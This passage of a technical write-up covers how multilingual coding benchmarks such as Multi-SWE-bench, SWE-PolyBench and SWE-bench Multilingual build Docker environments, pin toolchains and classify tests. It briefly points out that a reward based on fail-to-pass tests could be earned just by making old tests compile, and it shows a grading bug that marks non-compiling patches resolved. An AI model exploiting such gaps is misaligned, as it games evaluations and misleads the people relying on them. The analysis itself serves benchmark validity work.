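Repeated downloads also slowed the work. Under the harness's setup instructions, users clone the six repositories once and reuse the local copies in later evaluations. The recommended way to check the installation is then to run the developers' own fix for one Dubbo issue.

### The first Java scores

Zan, Huang and colleagues tested several language models with SWE-agent, a program that lets a model browse a repository, edit files and run commands. The best model resolved nine of the 91 issues, or 9.89%. Because there were so few issues, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 18%.

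The group cautioned that the agent did not have a configured environment for every issue. The harness graded every patch in a Docker image with the right JDK and libraries, but without a comparable setup while writing the patch, the agent could not compile its changes or reproduce the reported bug. A missing import takes seconds to fix after a compiler error, but if the code is first compiled during grading, the patch fails. The 9.89% score therefore partly reflects the missing setup, but it is not possible to tell from the score by how much.

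The same group continued the work in Multi-SWE-bench. Its Java part has grown to 128 issues from nine repositories, according to *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). Developers still report Java results on it, as in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), but those rates are not directly comparable with the first scores because they come from a different set of issues.

### The Java part of SWE-PolyBench

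In April 2025, Rashid and colleagues at AWS AI Labs released SWE-PolyBench, with 2,110 tasks in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. They too configured the Dockerfiles by hand, one for each repository or, where necessary, for each base commit. The published dataset, Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench*, includes the complete Dockerfile and test command for every task, so a user can inspect or rebuild the environment for one Java issue without the rest of the harness.

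The choice of repositories probably made the builds easier. Rashid and colleagues required at least 100 pull requests and an update within the previous 12 months, which excludes abandoned projects. They also left out pull requests whose fix adds new files that the tests use, because a system could write correct code under different names. This rule likely excludes many Java changes. Java's compiler requires a public class to be in a file of the same name, so a fix that introduces such a class usually adds a file.

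| Language | Pull requests collected | With tests | Final tasks | Share kept at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 69,374 | 1,433 | 165 | 12% |
| Python | 57,327 | 1,012 | 199 | 20% |
| TypeScript | 151,836 | 3,042 | 729 | 24% |
| JavaScript | 138,713 | 3,136 | 1,017 | 32% |

Java has the lowest yield at the last step, and only six of its 17 repositories remain. That step combines losses from failed builds, missing fail-to-pass tests and the rule about new files, so the table does not show how much of the loss is due to compilation. SWE-bench-java had kept 137 of 1,979 issues (7%) at the equivalent point, before manual review. Both benchmarks lost around nine in ten Java candidates that had a linked issue and tests.

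Rashid and colleagues evaluated three agents, each using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the 165 Java tasks. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, resolved 10.9%. Aider, a pair-programming tool, resolved 15.8%, and SWE-agent resolved 16.4%, one task more than Aider. On the Python tasks, the same agents resolved between 20.1% and 24.1%.

The agents' own environments again affected the results. Aider and Agentless normally run a project's existing tests to check a patch before submitting it. Rashid and colleagues turned this step off for all languages because it would have required a test command for each task and a log parser for each testing framework. SWE-agent could run commands, but it needed Python 3.11 and other software inside the project's image. Some images could not support this because their version of glibc, the C library that most Linux programs depend on,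 was too old.

Rashid and colleagues could not combine the two for 129 tasks across the four languages, so they ran SWE-agent on those tasks in a general-purpose image originally made for the JavaScript tasks. SWE-agent produced patches for 111 of them, and the other 18 counted as unresolved. The image might well have lacked the right JDK for an old Java project, but the harness still graded the patches in the correct environment.

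Amazon's team has also published a smaller, verified version of the dataset. The team has since removed duplicates, leaving 69 Java tasks, according to Amazon Science. In a separate revision, it corrected outdated entries and removed one task with flaky tests.

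## Adding Rust, Go, C and C++, spring 2025

Two benchmarks brought Rust, Go, C and C++ into the SWE-bench format in spring 2025. *Multi-SWE-bench*, released in April by the SWE-bench-java group, has 1,632 issues in seven languages. A later version adds Python, for a total of 2,132 issues. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Kabir released at about the same time as the first version, has 300 tasks. People still worked out the environments for both benchmarks by hand.

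### Choosing repositories that build

*Multi-SWE-bench* accepted a repository only if its latest commit built successfully and it had continuous-integration files. These files, which developers write for services such as GitHub Actions, often specify the operating system, compiler and build commands.

A working latest commit is weak evidence that a base commit from three years earlier will work, because the developers may have changed the build since. The continuous-integration files are more helpful because they are in the version history, so a builder can open them as they were at the base commit and see what the developers used then.

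Some names in these files now refer to different versions, though. In July 2021, a GitHub Actions file that specified `ubuntu-latest` and Rust's `stable` compiler got Ubuntu 20.04 and Rust 1.53. The same names now select much newer versions, so the builder has to work out the version numbers from the date of the commit.

The group then divided each project's dependencies into those shared across the repository and those specific to one pull request. In a C project, the compiler and build tool would usually be shared, while a newly adopted library might be specific to one pull request. After the group had repaired or discarded the failed builds, 68 annotators reviewed 2,456 candidates and kept 1,632 issues.

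Kabir chose languages from Stack Overflow's annual developer survey and searched the 100 most-starred GitHub repositories in each for ones that used English and had many candidate issues. Kabir took the build and test commands from the contribution guidelines and GitHub Actions files, and dropped projects that did not build locally or took too long.

The two benchmarks have seven C, C++ and Rust repositories in common, including jq, fmt and tokio, but they distribute their issues very differently:

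| Language | *Multi-SWE-bench* | Largest repository | SWE-bench Multilingual | Largest repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 239 issues, 10 repositories | clap (132) | 43 tasks, 7 repositories | tokio (9) |
| Go | 428 issues, 3 repositories | cli (397) | 42 tasks, 5 repositories | Caddy (14) |
| C | 128 issues, 3 repositories | ponyc (82) | 30 tasks, 4 repositories | Redis (12) |
| C++ | 129 issues, 5 repositories | nlohmann/json (55) | 12 tasks, 2 repositories | fmt (11) |

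Much of the work of finding a good environment for cli/cli carries over to 397 issues. SWE-bench Multilingual has only about seven tasks per repository, and they often come from different years and need different compilers. A shared environment image is therefore of little use, and Kabir set the commands for each task separately. By comparison, LogicStar, a software company, counted 63 environment layers for 500 of SWE-bench's Python tasks, or about eight tasks per layer.

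Most people who run the benchmark never repeat this work. According to SWE-bench's *Harness API*, each task record now specifies a stored image, an evaluation script and a log parser. The harness downloads the image if it is missing, and uses Dockerfiles from a separate task repository only if the user supplies that repository. Version pinning still matters when the builders first make an image, when someone rebuilds it, and whenever a test command downloads something.

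The test command also has to compile the patched code within the time limit. EvalScope, which can run SWE-bench Multilingual with the official images, allows 30 minutes for the final check of each patch. How much of the work can be done beforehand, when the image is built, depends on the language.

### Rust and the missing lockfile

Rust developers usually install their toolchain with rustup, which can keep several compiler versions on the same machine. A repository can specify a version in a `rust-toolchain.toml` file. Recent versions of nushell, a command-line shell that appears in both benchmarks, specify an exact release this way.

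rustup gives this file priority over the image's default compiler. Suppose that a builder starts from an image with Rust 1.75 and the file requests 1.77.2. By default, rustup downloads 1.77.2 the first time a build command runs. The builder may not notice, but in a container without internet access, every test run would fail. A file that requests `stable` avoids neither problem and also selects a different compiler at each new release.

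If there is no toolchain file, the builder can check `Cargo.toml`, the configuration file for Rust's build tool, Cargo. Its `rust-version` field gives the oldest compiler the project supports, but the newest compiler may not work. Rust's developers try to keep old code compiling, but in July 2024 an addition to the standard library in Rust 1.80 made a line in the widely used `time` library ambiguous, so versions of `time` 0.3 before 0.3.35 no longer compiled. A project that depended on one of them could build with Rust 1.79 and fail with 1.80, even if all its library versions were pinned.

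A Rust project's `Cargo.toml` gives a range of allowed versions for each library. For example, "1.2" allows any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Cargo selects versions within these ranges and records them in `Cargo.lock`, along with checksums of the downloaded code. Later builds with this lockfile use the same versions.

Many older Rust libraries, including tokio, do not have a lockfile in their repositories. Until August 2023, Cargo's documentation advised library developers to leave it out, and Cargo's template for new libraries listed it in .gitignore. When Cargo builds an old tokio commit, it therefore selects the newest dependency versions that tokio's version ranges allow on the day of the build. Some of these probably need a newer compiler than the one the builder chose to match the age of the code.

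The builder can lower individual dependency versions with `cargo update --precise` until the project compiles. Since Rust 1.84, released in January 2025, Cargo also has an option to prefer versions that work with an older compiler, but this works only for libraries whose developers declared a minimum Rust version. The builder then has to save the resulting lockfile in a format the old Cargo can read, because releases before 1.78 cannot read the newest format.

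The libraries listed in a Rust lockfile usually remain available because crates.io, the public registry for Rust libraries, rarely deletes a published version. Developers can "yank" a faulty version, which keeps Cargo from selecting it for new lockfiles, but existing lockfiles still work.

The following Dockerfile prepares a hypothetical repository with several packages, including `codec`, and no lockfile of its own:

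```dockerfile
FROM rust:1.75.0-bookworm
COPY base/ /repo/
# Saved from a working build
COPY Cargo.lock /repo/
WORKDIR /repo
RUN cargo fetch --locked
RUN cargo test --locked --offline -p codec --no-run
CMD cargo test --offline -p codec --no-fail-fast
```

`cargo fetch` downloads every library in the lockfile, and `--no-run` compiles the tests without running them. `--locked` makes Cargo stop if the lockfile does not match `Cargo.toml`, which is a useful check while building the image. The last line omits `--locked` because an AI system might add a library to `Cargo.toml` without updating the lockfile. Cargo can then update the lockfile itself, provided the image contains the library. To include any library the developers' fix adds, the builder can fetch the fixed version's dependencies in a separate stage, as in the Java example.

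Cargo keeps compiled code in a directory named `target`. After a patch, it recompiles the packages that changed and those that depend on them, and reuses the rest. This saves a lot of time in a project with hundreds of libraries, but the test command must use the same compiler flags and optional features as the image build, because a different flag can make Cargo recompile everything.

Cargo normally detects changes by comparing modification times. Applying a patch gives the edited files a new modification time, so Cargo detects the change. But if a harness copies in a test file and preserves a modification time older than the last build, Cargo may run the old compiled test.

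If a patch does not apply, SWE-bench's harness restores the repository with `git checkout` and `git clean -fd` before trying another method. These commands delete new files except those that Git ignores. Rust projects normally ignore `target`, so the compiled libraries in it survive. A lockfile that the builder has added also survives if the project ignores it, as tokio does.

According to Kabir, the median tokio task in SWE-bench Multilingual has one fail-to-pass test and 16 pass-to-pass tests, far fewer than the hundreds in the average tokio task of *Multi-SWE-bench*. Kabir's validation procedure runs only the tests relevant to an issue, which reduces compilation but gives less protection against regressions elsewhere. Running fewer tests also helps with parsing, because SWE-bench's Rust parser records each test by name alone. If two packages had a test with the same name, the later result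 would replace the earlier one.

### Go's module files

Go projects are easier to rebuild because the main configuration file, `go.mod`, also does most of the work of a lockfile. It gives a minimum version for each required module, which is a library in Go's packaging system. The build uses the highest of these minimums and ignores newer releases. If the project requires version 1.2.0 of a module and one of its dependencies requires 1.4.0, Go selects 1.4.0 even if 1.9.0 is available. In general, with R(m) as the set of versions of module m that the project and its dependencies require, the rule is:

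selected version of m = max R(m)

New releases do not change R(m), so they do not change an old build. A second file, `go.sum`, contains the modules' checksums, and the build stops if a download does not match its checksum.

By default, Go downloads modules through a proxy, a server run by Google that stores copies of public modules. The proxy can usually supply a module even after the author deletes the original repository. These protections do not cover projects from before 2018, when Go introduced modules. The builder may have to reconstruct these projects' dependencies from the files of an older packaging tool.

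The `go.mod` file also has a `go` line with a language version, which has been a strict minimum for the toolchain since Go 1.21. An optional `toolchain` line can suggest a newer release, which Go downloads automatically by default. The official Docker images for Go turn off these downloads, so a base commit that requires a newer toolchain than the image contains fails immediately with a clear error. For a benchmark, this is better than a successful build that relies on a download.

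Neither line sets an upper limit, but Go uses the language version to preserve some old behavior. For example, Go 1.22 changed how variables work in loops, but only for modules whose `go` line specifies 1.22 or later.

A newer toolchain can still make tests fail because `go test` runs a few code checks first. Go 1.15 added a check for expressions such as `string(i)`, where `i` is an integer, which produce the character with that number rather than the number's digits. If a test package from 2018 contains this mistake, its tests may run with Go 1.14 but not with Go 1.15. The builder can use the older toolchain or turn the checks off with `-vet=off`.

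This Dockerfile prepares the hypothetical duration library from the first section:

```dockerfile
FROM golang:1.21.5-bookworm
WORKDIR /repo
COPY base/go.mod base/go.sum ./
RUN go mod download
COPY base/ ./
RUN go test -run '^$' ./...
ENV GOPROXY=off
CMD go test -v -count=1 ./...
```

`go mod download` needs only `go.mod` and `go.sum`, so a Go project's dependencies can be installed before its code, as SWE-bench's image layers require. Tasks with identical module files can share the dependency layer. The builder can also download the modules for the developers' fix in a separate stage, using only the fix's module files and none of its source code.

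The pattern `^$` matches no test name, so this command compiles every test program without running any tests. Setting `GOPROXY` to `off` prevents later downloads, and `-count=1` stops Go from reusing earlier test results. Go looks up cached compiled code by the contents of its inputs rather than their modification times, so a file with an old date does not cause the problem it can cause in Rust.

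Some repositories contain copies of their dependencies in a directory named `vendor`. They can be built without downloading those dependencies, but the copies can complicate patches. A Go build normally fails if `vendor` does not match `go.mod`, so an AI system that changes one has to update the other. Vendoring can also cause mistakes when a change is split into fix and test patches. For example, a project's copy of testify, a popular testing library, is in `vendor/github.com/stretchr/testify`, so a rule that searches file paths for "test" would assign an update of that library to the test patch.

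A Go package can call C functions through a feature named cgo, and it then needs a C compiler and possibly system libraries, which Go's module files do not cover. For example, Hugo, a website generator in SWE-bench Multilingual, has an extended edition that uses C and C++ code. Go's Debian-based images include a C compiler, but the smaller Alpine-based ones do not. Without a compiler, Go versions since 1.20 turn cgo off and leave out the files that use it. The package may then fail to compile, or the tests may run a different implementation.

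Caddy, a web server, is the largest source of Go tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual. According to Kabir, its median task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests. So for at least half of the Caddy tasks, grading does not check whether a patch broke an existing test, even though the image may build all of the code.

### C and C++ without a common package manager

C and C++ projects have no standard build tool. In SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, the database Redis uses Make, the JSON command-line tool jq uses Autotools, and the text-formatting library fmt uses CMake. There is also no standard lockfile that covers everything a project uses. Package managers such as Conan and vcpkg can pin library versions, but many established projects do not rely on them.

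The test output varies just as much. SWE-bench has one log parser for all seven Rust projects and one for all five Go projects, but five for the six C and C++ projects. Of those six, only Redis and its fork Valkey share a parser.

**Make and bundled libraries.** Make runs the commands in a Makefile and recompiles a file when its source has a newer modification time. The Redis repository includes the source code of its main dependencies, such as Lua and the memory allocator jemalloc, which fixes their versions at each commit. However, according to Redis's documentation, `make` does not rebuild these dependencies when their code changes. If a patch edits the bundled Lua code, the builder has to run `make distclean` before rebuilding, or the tests may use the old version.

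Redis's tests also require Tcl, a scripting language, so an image without it can compile Redis but can't run the tests. The test output adds the test file's location to a test's name only when the test fails. SWE-bench's parser removes the location so that the name stays the same before and after a fix.

jq uses Autotools for its build. Its developers write a description of the build, and `autoreconf` turns it into a script named `configure`, which examines the machine and writes the Makefiles. Different versions of the system's libraries can lead to different build settings, so the same commit can compile differently on two machines.

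jq uses the Oniguruma library to search text and includes it as a submodule, which is a link to an exact commit in another Git repository. The link fixes the version precisely but does not contain the code. A builder who checks out an old jq commit must also update the submodule, or the build may use the library's code from a different date. If the other repository has disappeared, the link is of no help.

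jq's repository also contains C code that another program, Bison, generated from a grammar file. A patch to the grammar has no effect until someone generates this code again, so an image without Bison can make a correct change appear useless.

**CMake** reads a project's `CMakeLists.txt` and writes build files for another tool, such as Make. The compiled files usually go in a separate directory. The fmt repository includes its own copy of the testing library GoogleTest, so a basic test build needs little beyond a compiler and CMake.

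The companion program `ctest` runs the test programs but does not compile them, so the test command for a project like fmt has to include a build.

CMake 4.0, released in March 2025, also removed support for projects that declare compatibility only with versions before 3.5. If an image installs the newest CMake, it can reject a `CMakeLists.txt` that worked for ten years. A command-line setting can raise the declared version, but installing an older CMake brings the image closer to what the developers used.

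Some CMake projects download files at unexpected times. For example, the tests for recent versions of nlohmann/json, a C++ library in both benchmarks, download sample JSON files from another repository when they run. The developers provide an option to use a local copy instead, and a benchmark that runs tests offline needs that option.

#### System packages and snapshots

On Debian and Ubuntu, the package manager apt installs the system packages that a C or C++ build needs. A base image such as `ubuntu:22.04` fixes the release, which limits how much package versions can change but does not pin them.

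Requesting an exact version of each package can make installation more likely to fail. The main archives usually keep only the current version of a package for each release, so the command fails once an update replaces the requested version. Snapshot archives solve this by storing packages as they were on past dates. Debian's archive goes back to 2005 and Ubuntu's to 2023. A builder can select one date and get a consistent set of packages.

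This Dockerfile uses a Debian snapshot for a jq commit from early 2024:

```dockerfile
FROM debian:bookworm-20240130
# Points apt to the archive of 30 January 2024
COPY snapshot.sources /etc/apt/sources.list.d/debian.sources
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y \
    build-essential autoconf automake libtool bison flex git
# Includes the submodule at its recorded commit
COPY base/ /repo/
WORKDIR /repo
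RUN autoreconf -i && ./configure --with-oniguruma=builtin && make
CMD make && make check
```

The file `snapshot.sources` may also need to turn off apt's check for expired package lists, since the lists in a snapshot are old by design. The tag in the first line fixes the date of the base image so that its installed packages match the snapshot.

The builder can start with a snapshot from the date of the base commit, but the developers may have been using an older Debian or Ubuntu release at the time. If the continuous-integration file names a release, it is a better guide.

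The compiler version is particularly important because many projects use `-Werror`, which turns compiler warnings into errors. A newer compiler usually has additional warnings, and old code that triggers one no longer builds. The builder can add `-Wno-error`, but it must come after `-Werror` because the later option takes precedence.

Other compiler changes break builds even without `-Werror`. GCC 14, released in 2024, rejects C code that calls an undeclared function, which earlier versions usually accepted with a warning. In GCC 13, some C++ standard headers stopped including `<cstdint>`, which defines types such as `uint32_t`, so code that used those types without including `<cstdint>` itself no longer compiled. Using an older compiler avoids all of these errors without changing the repository.

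### What stays fixed and what can change

The following table compares the three ecosystems when a builder uses only the files in the repository:

| | Rust | Go | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Fixed only if a toolchain file names an exact release | Minimum version in `go.mod` | Usually whatever the system provides |
| Libraries | Fixed if the repository has `Cargo.lock` | Fixed by `go.mod` | Fixed if bundled or in a submodule |
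| Old library versions | Rarely deleted from crates.io | Usually available from the proxy | Often missing from the main system archives |
| System libraries | Not fixed | Not fixed, but needed mainly for cgo | Not fixed |
| Detection of changed code | Modification times | File contents | Modification times with Make |

Go needs the least additional pinning, and the builder mostly has to choose the toolchain. A Rust application with a lockfile is nearly as easy, but for an old library without one, the builder may have to search for compatible versions. In C and C++, the difficulty varies by project. fmt has so few dependencies that an old compiler and CMake may be enough, but a program that uses several system libraries needs a snapshot or a stored image.

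As with the Java images, the builder has to download all dependencies in advance for the tests to run offline, because `Cargo.lock`, `go.mod` and submodule links fix versions but contain no library code.

The harness may be able to detect when something is missing from the environment. SWE-bench's current code searches the logs of unresolved tasks for signs of a broken environment, such as a failed network lookup or a lack of memory, and labels the tasks where it finds them. A Cargo download that fails because of a network lookup can trigger the label. The code doesn't look for a missing C header or a Go toolchain that is too old, so these failures can look like faulty patches. The labels are advisory, and a task with a broken environment still counts as unresolved.

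## Extracting fail-to-pass tests when the tests do not compile, from 2025

If a new test uses a name that only the developers' fix defines, compilation can fail before the fix is applied and the test run can produce no results, even when the image has the right toolchain and every library. Discarding every such candidate would remove a large share of the Rust and C++ issues, so the 2025 benchmarks needed rules for logs with missing results.

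### Three runs and four statuses

For each candidate, *Multi-SWE-bench* uses logs from three runs of the full test suite: on the base commit alone, with the test patch, and with both the test and fix patches. In each log, a test has one of four statuses: passed, failed, skipped or none. "Skipped" means that the test framework found the test but did not run it, for instance because the developers marked it as too slow. "None" means that the log contains no result for the test.

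A test's label depends only on the second and third runs. The benchmark has fail-to-pass, pass-to-pass, none-to-pass and skip-to-pass tests. Skip-to-pass tests are skipped in the second run and pass in the third.

Three filters then decide whether the candidate stays:

- No test may pass in the second run and fail in the third, since that would mean the developers' fix broke something.
- At least one test must fail in the second run and pass in the third.
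- No test may show an implausible sequence, such as a pass on the base commit, no result with the test patch and a failure after the fix.

The third filter is needed because a compile error can leave the second run with no results. The first filter then cannot detect a regression, but the run on the base commit can still show that the test used to pass.

### A Rust function that does not exist yet

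The hypothetical `codec` package from the previous section decodes messages whose first byte gives the length of the rest. Its `decode` function crashes when a message is cut short. A user asks for a way to find out how many bytes are missing, and the developers add a function named `try_decode`. They also add this test to `tests/decode.rs`:

```rust
#[test]
fn reports_missing_bytes() {
    // The first byte announces 4 bytes, but only 1 follows
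    let err = codec::try_decode(&[0x04, 0xAA]).unwrap_err();
    assert_eq!(err.missing(), 3);
}
```

The package already has 19 tests. Cargo compiles each file in the `tests` directory into its own program, and the unit tests in `src/lib.rs` into another.

| Tests | Base commit | With test patch | With test patch and fix patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reports_missing_bytes` | none | none | pass |
| 8 older tests in `tests/decode.rs` | pass | none | pass |
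| 5 tests in `tests/encode.rs` | pass | none | pass |
| 6 unit tests in `src/lib.rs` | pass | none | pass |

In the second run, the compiler cannot find `try_decode`. Only one of the three test programs uses it, but `cargo test` compiles every program it will run before starting any of them, so a single compile error leaves the log empty.

All 20 of the task's tests are none-to-pass. The builders would have to discard the task under the second filter, even though the bug is real, the fix works and the environment is sound.

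### The published counts contradict the stated rule

*Multi-SWE-bench* nevertheless contains many tasks like this one. As the first section showed, the average tokio task depends almost entirely on none-to-pass tests. The 55 nlohmann/json issues average 0.0 fail-to-pass and 42.9 none-to-pass tests. Since the 0.0 is rounded, these issues could have at most two fail-to-pass tests in total, so at least 53 of them have none.

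The second filter, applied as the builders describe it, would have removed nearly all of these issues. Judging by the counts, they used a looser rule that accepts a none-to-pass test in place of a fail-to-pass test. For tokio there was probably no alternative, because almost nothing else in its tasks checks the fix.

The share of listed tests without a result before the fix is about 1.5% for cli/cli, 43% for clap, 50% for fmt and 92% for tokio. The figure for cli/cli is probably low largely because Go builds a separate test program for each package. The Python tasks have no none-to-pass tests, partly because they come from SWE-bench, whose builders had already removed tasks with import errors.

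### What a none-to-pass list mixes together

In the `codec` example, one of the 20 listed tests checks the new behavior, and the other 19 are listed only because of the compile error. The second and third runs cannot separate them, but adding the run on the base commit would, because an old test has the sequence pass, none, pass and a new one has none, none, pass. This method would misclassify an old test if the developers had changed its assertions without renaming it, because the earlier version also passes on the base commit.

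The mixture does not affect whether a patch is accepted, since every listed test has to pass whatever its label. But it affects statistics about the tests and any training method that rewards a system for the share of fail-to-pass tests it passes. A patch could earn most of that reward just by making the old tests compile again.

*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect on statistics can be. They reuse the issues from *Multi-SWE-bench* for a different task, in which an AI system writes tests that reproduce a reported bug. They classify each test as either pass or fail. By their count, 75.8 of the 76.1 developer-written reference tests for an average Rust issue are fail-to-pass, as are all 18.2 for an average C++ issue. For an average Python issue, 2.2 of 3.9 are.

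Kusama and colleagues take the high overall share of fail-to-pass tests, about 87%, as a sign that most of these tests directly distinguish the faulty version from the fixed one. That is doubtful for Rust and C++. An average Rust fix probably doesn't change the behavior that 76 tests check. More likely, most of those tests could not compile without the fix. But compilation can't be the whole explanation, because JavaScript issues average 4.6 tests, and all of those are also fail-to-pass.

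A none-to-pass test is also weaker evidence than a fail-to-pass test that a task tests the right thing. It shows only that something in the fix patch was necessary to run it, whereas a fail-to-pass test ran on the faulty code and gave the wrong result. Suppose the developers of `codec` add a testing library to `Cargo.toml`. The split by file path puts that line in the fix patch, so a new test that uses the library gives no result in the second run and passes in the third, even if the function it tests has always worked.

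The builder can check whether a new test depends on the fix by applying the test patch with only the changes to build files. If the test passes, it doesn't test the fix. Kabir uses a simpler check for SWE-bench Multilingual, running the new tests before making any code changes and discarding the task if they pass. This check misses uninformative tests that don't compile without those changes.

Automated pipelines such as SWE-Bench++ have to interpret these logs without an annotator for each task. SWE-Bench++ generates tasks in several languages and extracts the tests in a separate stage. A failed build in the second run is easiest to interpret when both the base commit and the fixed version compile. A missing symbol is then a likely cause, and the compiler's error message can confirm it.

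If the base commit also fails to build, the developers' fix may have repaired the build as a side effect, for example by updating a library that is no longer available. Every test then becomes none-to-pass. A system that fixes the reported bug but does not update the library would fail all of them, even though the issue may not mention the library.

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, validate each candidate with two runs instead of three, one with the test patch and one with both patches. They keep a candidate if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. If a test missing from the first run's log counts as failed, compiled-language tasks like the `codec` one stay in the dataset with long lists of fail-to-pass tests; otherwise, they are removed.

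### A correct patch under another name

As with `ErrNoUnit` in the duration library, a working patch for the `codec` issue can fail because it uses a name the tests don't expect. If an AI system calls its function `decode_checked`, `tests/decode.rs` does not compile, and all 20 tests are missing from the log.

The system would have to match more than the name. The test calls `try_decode` directly on the package, so the function must be public and accessible at that path. It must also accept the test's input and return Rust's `Result` type, with an error that has a `missing` method returning a number. If the developers had compared two error values with `assert_eq!` instead, the error type would also have to support comparison and debug printing, which usually takes one extra line above its definition. A patch without that line would fail to compile even if every name were right. Python would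 check few of these requirements before the test ran.

This is an extreme case of a general problem with the format. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, lists three symptoms of poor design, one of which is that grading against a single reference solution penalizes equally valid alternatives. In a compiled language, the penalty can extend to every test in the run.

One remedy is to choose issues where the problem is unlikely to arise. Kabir rejected issues if the pull request took a different approach from the one proposed in the issue, or if the tests would exclude valid solutions, for instance by checking for a specific error message. This appears to have worked, since the median task has one or two fail-to-pass tests in every Rust, Go, C and C++ repository in the benchmark. These medians would be much higher if compile errors before the fix had been common and missing tests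 had counted as failed.

Selection gives the solver no extra information, but it changes what the benchmark measures. It leaves few issues that request a new function and a larger share of small corrections to existing behavior. The developers' fix in Kabir's median task changes ten lines.

The other remedy is to tell the system what the tests expect. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from 2025, adds structured requirements and interface specifications to its tasks, which people help write. According to Badertdinov and colleagues, fewer working fixes then fail because they use the wrong names. Their own dataset has more than 32,000 tasks, too many for manual work, so they generate the interfaces automatically. Each interface lists the methods or classes that the fix adds or changes and the tests use, with their signatures and a brief description.

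For the `codec` issue, an interface might look like this:

```rust
// Decodes a message, or reports how many bytes are missing
pub fn try_decode(input: &[u8]) -> Result<Vec<u8>, DecodeError>

impl DecodeError {
    // Number of bytes missing from the end of the message
    pub fn missing(&self) -> usize
}
```

With this information, a correct solution can compile with the test. But the interface also reveals that the solution should leave `decode` alone, add a second function, and define a new error type that stores a count. That leaves mostly a length comparison to write. In the Go example from the first section, an interface would have revealed almost nothing, because the user had already asked for `ErrMissingUnit`.

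An interface's location and description can leak other details. If the interface includes a file path or a class name, the system doesn't have to search a large repository for where to make the change. A description generated from the fix patch can reveal how the developers solved the problem, not only what their function returns. A person writing an interface can leave these details out, but an automated pipeline needs a separate check for them.

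Badertdinov and colleagues store the interfaces as metadata, so each user decides whether to show them to the system. Two resolution rates on the same tasks are therefore comparable only if both systems received the interfaces or neither did. Their pipeline also uses three language models to check whether each issue is specified well enough to implement, and keeps a task only if all three agree that it is. This filter does not address missing interface names. The request in the `codec` issue is clear enough to implement, but nothing in it suggests the name `try_decode`.

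### Whole test suites or selected files

Badertdinov and colleagues always run the full test suite because it covers more of the code and helps detect unintended side effects. *Multi-SWE-bench* does the same. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Multilingual run only the test files relevant to the issue.

Besides taking longer, a full run makes compile errors more damaging. `cargo test` without further options builds every test program in the package, so the undefined `try_decode` prevents all 20 tests from running. `cargo test --test encode` builds only the library and the tests in `tests/encode.rs`, which compile and pass. If the builder runs the three programs with separate commands, the five encoding tests and the six unit tests become pass-to-pass, and the none-to-pass list shrinks from 20 to nine. This adds little time because Cargo reuses the compiled libraries.

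The same separation makes the final grading more informative. If a submitted patch uses the wrong name, the issue remains unresolved, but someone who reads the log can see that the 11 tests outside `tests/decode.rs` still pass and that the patch did not break the library.

A harness that compiles and runs only selected test files can miss a patch that breaks another part of the project. In a C++ project, for example, a change to a shared header might stop another component from building while the selected test program still works. One compromise is to compile every test program but run only the relevant ones. This detects compilation failures, but not changes in the behavior of code whose tests are not run.

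Full runs can also include tests that examine the test suite itself. Kusama and colleagues describe a case in Catch2, a C++ testing library in the benchmark. An AI system wrote four tests for an issue, and all four passed with the developers' fix. But Catch2 has an existing test that runs many others together and compares their combined output with a saved copy. The four new tests changed that output, so the existing test failed. A system that adds its own tests while fixing a bug could cause the same failure.

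### Rebuilding before the tests

CTest does not compile anything itself, so the harness has to build a CMake project first and stop if the build fails.

Suppose that a C++ library rounds 2.5 down to 2 and an issue asks for 3. The developers fix the function and change the expected value in an existing test, `RoundTest.Half`. This is a proper fail-to-pass test, because it compiles before the fix and fails. The image also contains a test program compiled from the base commit, in which the test still expects 2. Now a system submits a patch with a syntax error, and the harness runs this command:

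```sh
cmake --build build ; ctest --test-dir build
```

The semicolon makes the shell run `ctest` even after the build fails. `ctest` then runs the old program, in which the old version of `RoundTest.Half` and the other tests pass, so the harness records the issue as resolved even though the patch does not compile. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, `ctest` would not run, and the listed tests would be missing from the log.

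The builder can find this mistake by submitting a patch with a deliberate syntax error and checking that the harness rejects it. Running the gold patch and validating the task do not expose the mistake, because every build in those steps succeeds.

Badertdinov and colleagues use a setup agent to work out each repository's build commands, and have it add an explicit recompilation step for languages such as C and C++. Kabir's validation procedure applies the test files, builds the code, applies the gold patch and then runs the tests. In a project that uses Make or CMake, the tests therefore run without the gold patch unless the test command rebuilds the code. Rust and Go projects avoid this problem because their test commands recompile the code.

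### Files left over from the system's own work

A system with a working toolchain usually compiles the project and runs some tests before it submits a patch. This can leave files in the repository that interfere with grading.

The most common way to extract a patch is to have Git list every difference from the base commit. The list includes object files and executables unless the project's `.gitignore` file excludes them. By default, Git records only that a binary file differs, and `git apply` cannot use such an entry. With the `--binary` option, the patch includes the file's contents, but applying it can still fail if the image already has a compiled file at the same path. Since `git apply` rejects the whole patch when any part of it fails, one object file can block a correct change to the source code. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports this problem for C and C++.

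The harness can leave binary files out of the patch, but this may drop an image or data file that the fix needs. A narrower solution is to build outside the repository, or to have Git ignore the build directory before the system starts. None of these methods helps with generated text files. If a system runs `autoreconf` in a project that tracks its `configure` script, the patch may contain thousands of changed lines unrelated to the issue.

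Tests that the system writes can also break the build. In the Go duration library, the developers add `TestMissingUnit` to the `parse` package's existing test file. A system might create a new file in the same package with a test of the same name. When the harness adds the developers' version, the package defines `TestMissingUnit` twice, and Go's compiler rejects it. Kusama and colleagues found a similar failure in an issue from ponyc, the compiler for the Pony language. A system wrote a working test but defined it again in a later edit, so the test suite no longer compiled.

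Removing the system's test files before grading prevents such conflicts. This is straightforward in Go, where test files have names that end in `_test.go`.

### Rust tests inside source files

Rust developers often put unit tests at the end of the file they test, in a module that the compiler includes only in test builds. The file's path, such as `src/lib.rs`, doesn't show that it contains tests, so benchmarks that separate tests from fixes by path treat these tests as part of the fix.

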